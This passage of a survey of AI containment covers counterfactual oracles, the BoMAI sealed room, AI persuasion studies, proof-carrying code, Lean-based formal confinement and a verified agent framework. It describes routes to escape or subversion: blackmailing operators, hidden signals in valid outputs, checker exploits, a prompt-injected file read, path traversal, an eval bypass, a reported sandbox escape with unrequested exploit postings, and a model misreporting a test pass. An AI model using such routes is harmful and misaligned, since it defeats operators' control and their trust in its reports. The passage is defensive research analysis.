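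Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone read it, company number $i$ made a profit of $26 - i$. If it was published and investors read it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones, as intended. A network rewarded for accuracy in the published cases could do better by predicting 10.5 for the same company. The profit would then be $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, exactly matching the prediction, but only because investors had read it.

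Predictions that ignore their own effects are useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions so that readers can prevent them from coming true. The paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so the operators don't have to discard any real answers.

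In the original design, the automatic system must be able to find out the right answer after an erasure. For example, the oracle will give useful predictions about a medical treatment only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

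Unlike a containment theorem, these arguments about rewards apply only to programs that choose their outputs to maximise the reward the operators defined. Training might produce a system that pursues something else. The list of permitted answers would still limit a low-bandwidth oracle, but a counterfactual oracle could write anything.

### The agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, also rely on rewards, but they put the person who reads the AI's output in the box with it. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer built into the wall of a sealed room where a human operator sits. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.

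The agent works in episodes and chooses its text only to maximise its reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends *before* the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent's reward for the episode is settled before the operator can carry anything out of the room, so a plan to gain power outside would not increase it.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that would keep information in while the door is closed. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining. The computer has no connection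 to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system.

The agent does not know at the start how its rewards work. It considers many *world-models*, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards, and it plans with whichever is most probable given its experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and the agent learns from the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become rare and that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

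However, two world-models can fit everything the agent has seen and still lead to very different plans. For example, one model might define the agent's reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the past if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an agent that plans with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that ends with someone changing the stored number.

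Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use to favour the harmless kind of model. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode should need more memory than one that follows only events inside it. If a model uses $\ell$ memory cells during an episode, its initial probability includes a factor of $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, ten extra cells make a model initially 1,024 times less probable.

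They call a model *benign* if, roughly, its rewards do not depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode could have affected. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr[\text{from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model}] = 1$$

In words, the designers can make it as likely as they want, short of certainty, that the agent eventually stops having any reason to influence the outside world. The argument rests on these assumptions:

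- The true world is among the models that the agent considers, and the mentor's true way of choosing actions is among the possibilities it considers for the mentor.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The agent cannot be built as described, because the assumption about the true world would require it to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer what they describe as preliminary evidence for the assumption about memory. Among programs that do well on a set of standard simulated tasks, they found that those for larger environments used more memory.

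The theorem also does not specify how many episodes the operators must wait. For the period before the agent becomes unambitious, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the room and the rule about the door.

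An agent with no goals outside the sandbox can still do damage there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give a *convincing* solution, which needs to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. If it proposes a drug that looks excellent but later proves poisonous, it has already received its full reward. They reply that people can learn from such failures. A team that has found one bad solution can ask for the best argument against the next, and gets better at judging with each round. This is reasonable if the team finds the fault before acting on the solution, or if the damage is small.

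They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the operator must then also give up any useful answer the agent produced in that episode.

### How readers respond

For a long time, the evidence about whether a boxed AI could persuade someone to release it came mainly from informal role-plays such as Yudkowsky's. Armstrong and O'Rourke report that the player acting as the AI succeeded surprisingly often. These games show that some people change their minds under pressure, but they are weak evidence about real operators because few games were played, a human played the AI, and a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous.

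*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides much better evidence about persuasion in general. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

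Randomly chosen laypeople raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems raised it by about 12.9 points. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them raised it by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

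The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, since the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied.

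This supports Yampolskiy's case for restricted answers, but it suggests that shortening messages is not enough. An AI limited to about 55 words per message was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and even one message of that length carries far more than twenty bits.

The study does not show that an AI could persuade a trained operator to break a rule. The participants were guarding nothing, did not know whether their partner was an AI, and had little to lose by changing their opinion or giving away a few pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is more reassuring about elections than about sandboxes, because an operator need only be persuaded long enough to open the sandbox.

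### Answers that leave no room for argument

An oracle that may return only a number, or one of five names, is much less able to persuade its user because it cannot plead or give reasons. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles that do only mathematics, and treats making them robust as an important step towards safe oracle AI. But it warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such an oracle to manipulate the user.

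The case for narrow answers is strongest when someone can check them. Suppose a university asks for an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. A short, ordinary program can look for clashes, so nobody has to trust the oracle or read its explanation. The oracle still has some influence because it chooses among the timetables that pass. If a thousand pass, its choice carries about ten bits of information. Some of those timetables may be bad in ways the university forgot to mention, such as putting all the hardest exams on one day, but the university can add a rule against that to the check.

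A narrow answer that nobody checks is still dangerous. The "yes" to the plant's managers contains no argument, but they may act on it because the oracle was right about the last 999 plants. A process with a long-term goal could earn that trust on purpose and then exploit it once. An oracle that optimizes only for its current reward has no reason to do this, but the managers would have to know that they had built that kind. If they inspect the valve instead of trusting the answer, they are safe from this lie whatever the oracle's goal.

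## Outputs that must come with a proof

The university could check its exam timetable with a short program that looks for clashes. If the boxed process delivers a program rather than a timetable, testing gives weaker evidence, because the operators can run the program on a thousand inputs and still miss the one where it misbehaves. They can instead require the process to submit a proof that each output meets a specification. The sandbox releases the output only if a small trusted checker accepts the proof.

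Write $\varphi(x, y)$ for "$y$ is an acceptable output for the request $x$". If the checker accepts only valid proofs, then

$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \text{if the sandbox releases } y \text{ in answer to } x, \text{ then } \varphi(x, y)$$

Like the folder monitor, the checker works without predicting what $P$ will do. An output without a valid proof stays inside, even if it is harmless.

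### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. A *packet filter* is a small program that looks at each packet of data arriving from the network and decides whether a user's application should receive it. It runs fastest inside the kernel, where a malicious filter could overwrite anything. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes how a kernel can accept such programs from strangers:

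1. The kernel's designers publish a *safety policy*. It sets out which operations are safe, what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program (the precondition), and what the program must guarantee when it finishes (the postcondition).
2. A fixed procedure turns the program's instructions into a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
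3. The program's author finds a proof of the formula and attaches it.
4. The kernel generates the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If it does, the kernel runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give a small example. The kernel keeps two words of memory for each user, a tag at address $a$ and a data word at $a + 8$. The user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program in the example adds one to the data when the tag allows it. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, adding a requirement for each use of memory and an "if" for each branch. Slightly simplified, the result is

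$$\mathrm{readable}(a) \;\land\; \mathrm{readable}(a+8) \;\land\; \big(\mathrm{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{writable}(a+8)\big)$$

for every address and every state of memory that satisfies the precondition. The precondition guarantees exactly these three things, so the proof is short.

Suppose a malicious author removes the test of the tag. The formula now requires $a + 8$ to be writable whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the precondition, so no proof exists. The kernel generates the formula from the altered code, so the author can't reuse the old proof, and the kernel accepts the altered program only if it is still safe.

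Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in machine language. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalents in the usual interpreted language, whose interpreter checks every memory access at run time.

The trusted computing base includes the checker (about five pages of C), the procedure that generates the formula, the rules of logic and arithmetic, and a model of the processor. The model leaves out caches and timing, so the proof does not cover the leaks that affected seL4.

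The policy for packet filters also has an empty postcondition. A certified filter cannot corrupt the kernel, but it may accept or reject any packet. On the network Necula and Lee recorded, a filter would make about 1,000 decisions a second, one for each packet, that its proof doesn't constrain. If the application detects intruders, a malicious filter could hide an intruder's packets from it.

### Why checking is cheap

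A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. The checker compares each step with its rule and doesn't need to know why the author chose it. Finding a proof requires a search. With 20 plausible moves at each of 30 steps, there are $20^{30}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{39}$, while checking the right one takes 30 comparisons. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line checker that can check any proof in standard set theory, in time proportional to the proof's length.

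For a program with loops, the hardest part of the proof is often finding an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop. The author has to supply it, and the checker only confirms that one pass preserves it. The checker always finishes, so the only effect of undecidability is that the operators must reject some safe programs because nobody can supply their proofs.

### The formal-confinement prototype

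Quinn Dougherty and colleagues applied this idea to AI systems in a prototype called formal confinement. His Toronto talk about it, *Formal Containment*, was announced with the claim of "a narrow form of enforceable safety". The prototype uses Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical statements and check their proofs. The AI's outputs are programs in Imp, a textbook language with little more than assignments, conditions and loops.

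The user writes a precondition $A$ and a postcondition $B$. The AI submits an Imp program $c$ with a Lean proof of the statement $\{A\}\,c\,\{B\}$, called a Hoare triple. Under the usual definition, this means that if $A$ is true when $c$ starts, and $c$ finishes, then $B$ is true at the end. For instance,

$$\{x > 0\}\quad y := x + 1 \quad \{y > 1\}$$

To prove it, we replace $y$ in the postcondition with $x + 1$. The result, $x + 1 > 1$, follows from $x > 0$. An Imp program cannot call another program, open a file or read a clock, so it meets Lampson's rules almost automatically.

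The developers had language models write programs and proofs, and measured the *verification burden*, the number of tokens used for the proof divided by the number used for the program. They reported burdens between 1.5 and 4.2, so a program that took 1,000 tokens to write would need 1,500 to 4,200 more for its proof. According to an attendee's notes, *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the method did not work well with the leading models of the time. The developers planned to try realistic programming languages and models that deliberately write subversive code.

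The guarantee does not depend on the AI's motives or on anyone understanding its weights. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay from the same line of research, rules out proofs about the neural network itself because they would take too many resources for anything like the leading models. The design is not meant to hold a scheming superintelligence, which, according to the essay, could probably still escape through side channels. The approach is a bet that AI systems will become far better than people at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

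The first part of that bet looks better than it did in 2025. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the leading models could translate the definitions, theorems and proofs of research papers into Lean well enough to verify non-trivial results.

### Attacks on the checker

An AI that cannot prove its output correct might try to fool the checker. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a submission may add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, and that a single contradiction in a proof system lets its user prove anything. Users of the proof assistant Agda had filed 83 reports of such contradictions, 9 of which were still open. Lean, another proof assistant, can also run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, before the proof reaches the checker. One commenter attributed this weakness to a lack of effort by Lean's developers rather than any basic difficulty,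 and knew of no holes in Lean's *kernel*, the part that re-checks a finished proof.

The kernel has only a couple of thousand lines, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, and whatever helps find the proof does not have to be reliable. The Lean project (2026) also lists kernels written by different people in different languages. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

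*OEIS Open* (2026), which tests how many open conjectures language models can prove, combines these defences. The AI agents could tamper with their own copy of Lean, so only the text of a proof leaves their container. A separate container with a clean copy of Lean compiles it. SafeVerify then runs the result through the kernel again and checks that it proves exactly the target statement, leaves the definitions unchanged and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Compiling the text can run code written in it, and the second container has to confine that code, so this design needs an ordinary sandbox as well as a proof checker.

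### Specifying a sorting routine

Even a perfect checker enforces only what the operators wrote down. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

The operators therefore add "and contains the same items". If this means only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, the program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The repair is to count. For an input $x$ and output $y$,

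$$\mathrm{count}(v, y) = \mathrm{count}(v, x) \quad \text{for every number } v$$

Now each input has only one right answer, since the smallest number must come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on.

The program can still take a century to finish. If the operators use the usual definition of Hoare triples, it may never finish, because a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition. The operators therefore have to ask for a proof that the program stops within some number of steps. In a language that can do more than Imp, they would also have to forbid the program from sending the list to somebody else. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes the approach as workable for pure functions, which only compute a result, but says that little of it yet works for programs with outside effects.

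Such gaps are easy to leave by accident, and a hostile process would look for them. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting routine. Gemini corrected the routine while writing the test, ran the corrected version and reported that it passed. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the general problem "specification risk", since Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one the user meant.

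### The choice among valid outputs

Suppose the list ranks 40 patients waiting for an operation by urgency score, and they form 20 tied pairs. Either patient in a pair may come first, so $2^{20}$ lists, or about a million, meet the specification.

In general, if $2^k$ outputs satisfy the specification, the process chooses $k$ bits, and a proof that the output meets the specification does not limit that choice. The process could use the 20 bits to signal to someone who sees the list. It could also do harm directly. If the surgeons have time for only 39 operations this week, the process decides which of the last two patients waits.

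The limit for oracles also applies here. If silence counts as an output, the process can make a disaster at most $2^k$ times as likely as choosing a valid output uniformly at random would. A tighter specification can lower this limit by reducing the number of valid outputs, but only if the remaining ones are not much more dangerous on average.

The best remedy is a specification that allows only one answer. If patients with equal scores must stay in order of arrival, only one list is valid, so the process can only return it or withhold it. The same is true of the prime factors in Christiano's encrypted box. The choice between returning and withholding the answer can still convey up to one bit per request.

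When several outputs mean the same thing, a trusted program can convert whatever the process submits to a *canonical form*, a standard way of writing it, such as 3/4 for 6/8. It could also put tied patients back in order of arrival, so the process wouldn't have to prove anything about ties.

Neither remedy works well for programs. Countless programs sort a list correctly, and their variable names, comments and order of instructions can all carry a message. The operators can strip out comments and rename variables, but no procedure can rewrite programs so that two of them end up identical exactly when they do the same thing. Such a procedure would decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is undecidable. If the operators need only sorted lists, they can keep the program in the sandbox and release the lists. They should also discard the proof after checking it, because its text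 could carry a message too.

A rule such as "the first valid timetable in alphabetical order" also gives a unique answer, but the process must then prove that no earlier timetable is valid. That proof may be far too long to find or check, even though checking any single timetable is quick.

### The argument for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code from packet filters to every powerful AI system and the machines it might misuse. AI would discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, and special hardware would run only those programs. DNA synthesisers, drones and data centres would also need a proof of safety before acting. People would write the specifications with help from AI, which could write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the software part of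 the plan "vericoding".

They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires a proof. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do it.

For an exactly described finite machine this is correct, because listing what happens in every state would be a proof. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states. Such a machine may be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down, so failing to find a proof does not show that it has a flaw. A proof also covers only the machine as described, and rowhammer works on machines that differ from their description.

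They also say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is easy to formalise, but a system that meets it could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

Some of the sharpest later criticism comes from people who work on similar methods. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world. It therefore treats proofs as one layer of defence among several, and reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the second gap. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a research agenda for boxing AI with formal methods, concedes that code can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous in some way nobody specified, and that the boxed AI may act through the person who reads its output.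 It says that nobody has "even remotely solved" the difficulty of writing specifications. One reader replied that better tools would only move the problem, because no check inside a formal system can establish that a specification fits the world, and the agenda's author agreed.

ARIA, a British research agency, proposes including part of the world in the specification. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs about how an AI system would behave in its surroundings. The system may be deployed only if the probability of an unsafe course of events is below a fixed limit for every starting condition in a plausible set. This is more realistic than requiring that nothing ever go wrong, but someone still has to choose the set and define "unsafe". ARIA acknowledged that most people considered such guarantees impossible or impracticable. Its *Safeguarded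 AI Programme Thesis V2* includes work on how people and AI can write and review the formal material together.

### Which tasks have an adequate specification

Mathematics suits the design best, because the theorem is the specification. *EconCSLib* points out that a person has to read only the statement and the definitions, even if the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Operators who only want to know whether a conjecture is true can release just the word "proved", which the process cannot make false.

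Some software also has a precise specification before anyone writes the code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code in real use into Lean, use libraries of mathematical definitions to state what it should compute, and have AI systems find the proofs. Faulty proofs do no harm because Lean's kernel rejects them. But the translation tools must be correct, or the proofs are about a different program.

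Optimisation problems often have short certificates. Suppose the process claims that the shortest route from a depot to a hospital is 12 kilometres long. It submits the route and a number $d$ for each junction, with $d = 0$ at the depot and $d = 12$ at the hospital. The checker confirms that for every road from $u$ to $v$,

$$d(v) \le d(u) + \mathrm{length}(u, v)$$

$d$ therefore rises by at most the distance travelled along any route, so no route to the hospital is shorter than 12 kilometres. The check takes one pass through the list of roads. It proves that the route is the shortest on the map, but the route may still cross a bridge that is about to collapse.

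People disagree about what counts as good advice or good public policy, or recognise it only after seeing its effects. *Proofs, Not Prayers* suggests that the properties to be proved could encode the general values we want an AI to follow. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that any formula for human values would have loopholes, and that a system optimising hard against it would find them. The second view is more convincing, given that even defining "sorted" took three attempts. At AI Engineer's *World's Fair 2026* (2026), a speaker named Meijer made the related point that a proof system cannot supply the meaning of an undefined safety policy.

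Experiments on people have a further difficulty. An AI system that designs a drug trial can prove that the trial has enough participants to detect an effect of a given size, under stated statistical assumptions, and that no participant receives more than a set dose. But it cannot prove from existing knowledge that this dose is safe, because the trial is meant to find that out.

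## An AI agent framework verified at its action boundary

Asking for a proof with each output works when the operators want one result, such as a sorted list. But an agent may read files, call tools and send messages hundreds of times in a single task, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney prove limits on such an agent by verifying the software that carries out its actions, so the agent doesn't have to supply any proofs.

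### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers run it inside an *agent framework*, a program built around a loop. The framework sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, reads the reply, carries out the requested action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

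Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare an agent's model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and its framework to a kernel that decides which requests to carry out. They tested four similar agents, including OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with access to its user's files, email and accounts. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Such agents usually also have security rules in the model's instructions, but later text in the conversation can override them.

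Moon and Varshney put the rules in code. Every request must be a *typed action*, a value in one of a few fixed forms, such as "read the file at this location" or "call this tool". A parser turns the model's text into an action, and the framework's *dispatch loop* determines what happens to it.

Their proof treats the model as an "oracle" that may return any action at any step. (Armstrong uses the word differently, for question-answering systems.) Klein and colleagues treated user programs the same way when they verified seL4.

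### The theorem

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model $M$ contains little more than the policy needs, while the operational model $I$ follows the dispatch loop in detail. Each takes one action at a time and emits an *event*, which records an outside effect such as reading a file. If the loop rejects an action, it emits an event that stands for "nothing happened".

Let $a$ be a finite sequence of actions, and let $\Pi_M$ and $\Pi_I$ be the policy as stated for each description. Moon and Varshney prove that:

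1. For every $a$, every event that $M$ emits satisfies $\Pi_M$.
2. $I$ refines $M$, as seL4's code refines its specification. Whenever $I$ takes a step, $M$ can take a matching step with the same action and emit a matching event.
3. If an event of $I$ matches an event of $M$ that satisfies $\Pi_M$, then the event of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$.

It follows that

$$\text{for every } a \text{ and every event } e \text{ that } I \text{ emits on } a:\quad e \text{ satisfies } \Pi_I$$

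Every run of $I$ has a counterpart in $M$ with the same actions and matching events, by (2). The counterpart's events satisfy $\Pi_M$ by (1), so the events in the run of $I$ satisfy $\Pi_I$ by (3). Refinement can break secrecy, which the seL4 researchers had to guard against, but it preserves this policy because the policy applies to each event separately.

The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, with the verified loop as the interface. Under this assumption, every outside effect corresponds to some event of $I$ and therefore obeys the policy.

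The researchers wrote the models and proofs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses the Z3 solver to check that code has the properties its author claims. Dafny then translated the verified loop into Python. The trusted computing base includes the policy, the definition of "matching", Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into actions, but not the AI model, its training or its prompts. The proofs don't cover the Python itself, so the researchers tested it with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified an agent framework in this way before.

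### One allowed and one refused action

They chose PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph whose nodes each do one piece of work, and the label that a node returns determines which node runs next. In the verified version an action can take four forms, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if its location is inside one folder, the workspace.
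- It may call a tool only if the tool is on a fixed list.
- It may take another step only while the number of steps is within a limit.

Suppose the workspace is `/work`, the list contains only a web search, and the limit is 20 steps. The model outputs a request to read `/work/notes.txt`. The parser turns this into a read action. The loop checks that the file is inside the workspace, emits a read event and returns the file's contents.

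Next the model calls the search tool, and one result is a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents to read `/home/ann/keys.txt`. The model follows them, and the parser produces another well-formed read action. The file is outside `/work`, so the loop emits no read event and the file stays unread, even if nothing identifies the web page as an attack.

The folder rule shows that the protection depends on the exact policy. The theorem requires each recorded location to *start with* the workspace's location. If locations are plain text, then `/work/../home/ann/keys.txt` starts with `/work` but leads to Ann's keys. Reading that file would satisfy the policy, and the theorem would still be true. The framework therefore has to resolve links and `..` before the comparison, as WaVe does for WebAssembly modules.

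### Four runs and an empty condition

Moon and Varshney built an automatic pipeline that used two language models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs.

When the model writes the safety property, an *information barrier* lets it see the interface and a template of the rules, but not the code. If it could see the code, it might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which would be true but useless. Before the final proof, the pipeline checks that the specification is valid Dafny, that verification fails when most of the proof is removed, and that it also fails when a language model inserts a plausible mistake. A specification that still passed after either change would be too weak.

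The pipeline was tested on two workflows, one that reads files and one that answers questions by looking up documents, each with and without the barrier. In all four runs, every path through the workflow passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof. Verifying a path took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Removing the barrier increased token use by 25 to 56 per cent because the model then had to read the code as well.

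One of these successful proofs, for the document workflow, did not cover the effect that needed to be controlled, which is reading a document. The code permits reading only documents on a list, but the template had places only for file locations, tool calls and a step count.

With the barrier in place, the model recorded each document as though it were a tool call. The rule "every tool call is on the list" then meant that every document was on the list, which was the right condition under the wrong name. Without the barrier, the model could see from the code that documents and tool calls were different things, so it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule became

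$$\text{for every } c \in \varnothing:\quad c \text{ is on the list}$$

which is true whatever documents the agent reads. Dafny proved it, just as an empty output satisfied the first specification of the sorting routine. The three checks missed the problem because they examine a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety condition applies to at least one thing in some state the workflow can reach.

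This happened in a framework chosen for its simplicity, and researchers were examining the results. In a framework with dozens of action types, an operator who saw only that every proof had succeeded could easily miss an empty condition.

### Does a more capable AI weaken the guarantee?

The conference abstract of *Containment Verification* describes the guarantee as "invariant to model capability" within the typed action boundary. A later abstract drops this phrase and says only that the guarantee is independent of alignment, but the paper still argues for the stronger claim. Most safety methods depend on how a model behaves, which becomes harder to verify as the model improves. This guarantee depends on whether ordinary code matches its specification, and installing a better model does not change that.

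The claim is true of the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions, including any that a superintelligence would choose.

The operators' safety still depends on which model they run. The theorem assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that no effect can bypass the loop. If that assumption is false, a weak model may never find the bypass, while a strong one may find and exploit it in minutes. The operators therefore need better evidence for effect exclusivity as models improve, even though the theorem stays the same.

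The parser could provide such a route because it handles the model's text before any action exists. Suppose a programmer passes that text to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, and expects the result to be an action. The model can reply with code that deletes a file and then returns a harmless read request. The verified loop receives only the read request. Python makes this easy because, like ordinary Java, it gives any code it runs ambient authority over files and the network.

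Moon and Varshney state that the theorem does not cover effects from direct Python calls, code in other languages, simultaneous threads, bugs in the runtime or the operating system's kernel, or hardware faults. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox and reviewing the parser and the code around it.

They also warn that the guarantee is strong only if the interface is narrow. A shell is a tool that runs any command on the computer. If the operator adds one to the list of allowed tools, every call to it satisfies the rule that tools must be on the list, whether the command shows a folder's contents or erases the disk. The theorem still holds, but the agent can now do anything the shell can, so any limits must come from whatever confines the shell. This is a serious limitation in practice, because today's coding agents do much of their work through a shell.

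### Evidence that nothing bypasses the boundary

Some newer work tries to support effect exclusivity instead of only assuming it. *Airlock* (2026) puts an agent's supervisor in a separate, hardware-protected virtual machine to preserve the policy and logs even if the agent takes over both its sandbox and the operating system beneath it. File and network operations outside the sandbox must still go through the supervisor. *Airlock* does not claim to remove every timing or covert channel, or to establish the intent behind actions the policy permits.

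*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) still assumes that the hooks in the operating system's kernel catch all of the agent's effects, but it clearly separates this assumption from what it proves. Lean checks the formal theorems, which gives no evidence that the hooks in the deployed system catch everything.

Another approach is to search the sandbox's own code for flaws. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, proposes doing this with Z3 before anyone runs an AI system inside. His tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic errors in C and C++ code. Suppose a program reserves memory for $n$ items of 16 bytes each and calculates the total as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero at $2^{32}$. If $n = 2^{28}$, then

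$$16 \times 2^{28} = 2^{32}, \text{ which the program stores as } 0$$

The program reserves no memory and then overwrites nearby memory. Z3 can automatically find a value of $n$ that causes this. If the programmer first rejects any $n$ above $2^{28} - 1$, the largest possible total is $2^{32} - 16$, and Z3 confirms that no value of $n$ causes an overflow.

Blain presents the method as a response to an incident with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services. The model gained broad internet access, sent the message, and then took further actions nobody had requested. These included posting details of the exploit on public websites,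 according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*.

Blain wrongly describes the message to the researcher as uninstructed, although it was part of the task. He also dates the test to 7 April 2026, which is actually the date on Anthropic's system card.

More importantly, Anthropic has not published the flaw that the model exploited. Blain's claim that COBALT could have found it depends on three assumptions: that the sandbox's source code was in C or C++ and available to the tool, that the flaw was an arithmetic overflow, and that COBALT covers that type of overflow. He states these assumptions and calls the second unverified. But the claim rests almost entirely on them, so it gives little reason to think that COBALT would have prevented the escape.

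The evidence that COBALT finds real bugs is stronger. The developers of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, confirmed one of its reports the same day and merged a fix, though nobody has shown that the bug affected security. A maintainer of Mosquitto, a messaging program, acknowledged another. Blain says the security teams acknowledged every pattern he reported to them, but two of his four main cases are NASA projects, and for those he records only that he sent the reports.

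His formulas describe small fragments of each program, so a flaw that Z3 finds may be unreachable in the complete program, and he does not measure how often this happens. His proof that the wolfSSL fix works also does not test the fix. He asks Z3 whether a 32-bit number can be greater than the largest 32-bit number, which is impossible with or without the fix.

COBALT is therefore best understood as a bug-finding tool. Finding no overflow in one calculation doesn't show that the rest of the sandbox is safe, and many escapes, such as the one caused by Wasmer's use of the wrong file location, involve no faulty arithmetic. The proofs for vWasm and seL4 cover far more because they rule out whole classes of effect for every program that might run inside.

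Blain also describes a filter for agents' actions, which would have blocked the later postings if they had gone through it. The filter refuses all email and all connections to outside networks, so it would be useless for an agent whose job is to answer customers' emails. Blain accepts that once a model has escaped, its actions may no longer go through the filter.

### Permitted actions that do harm

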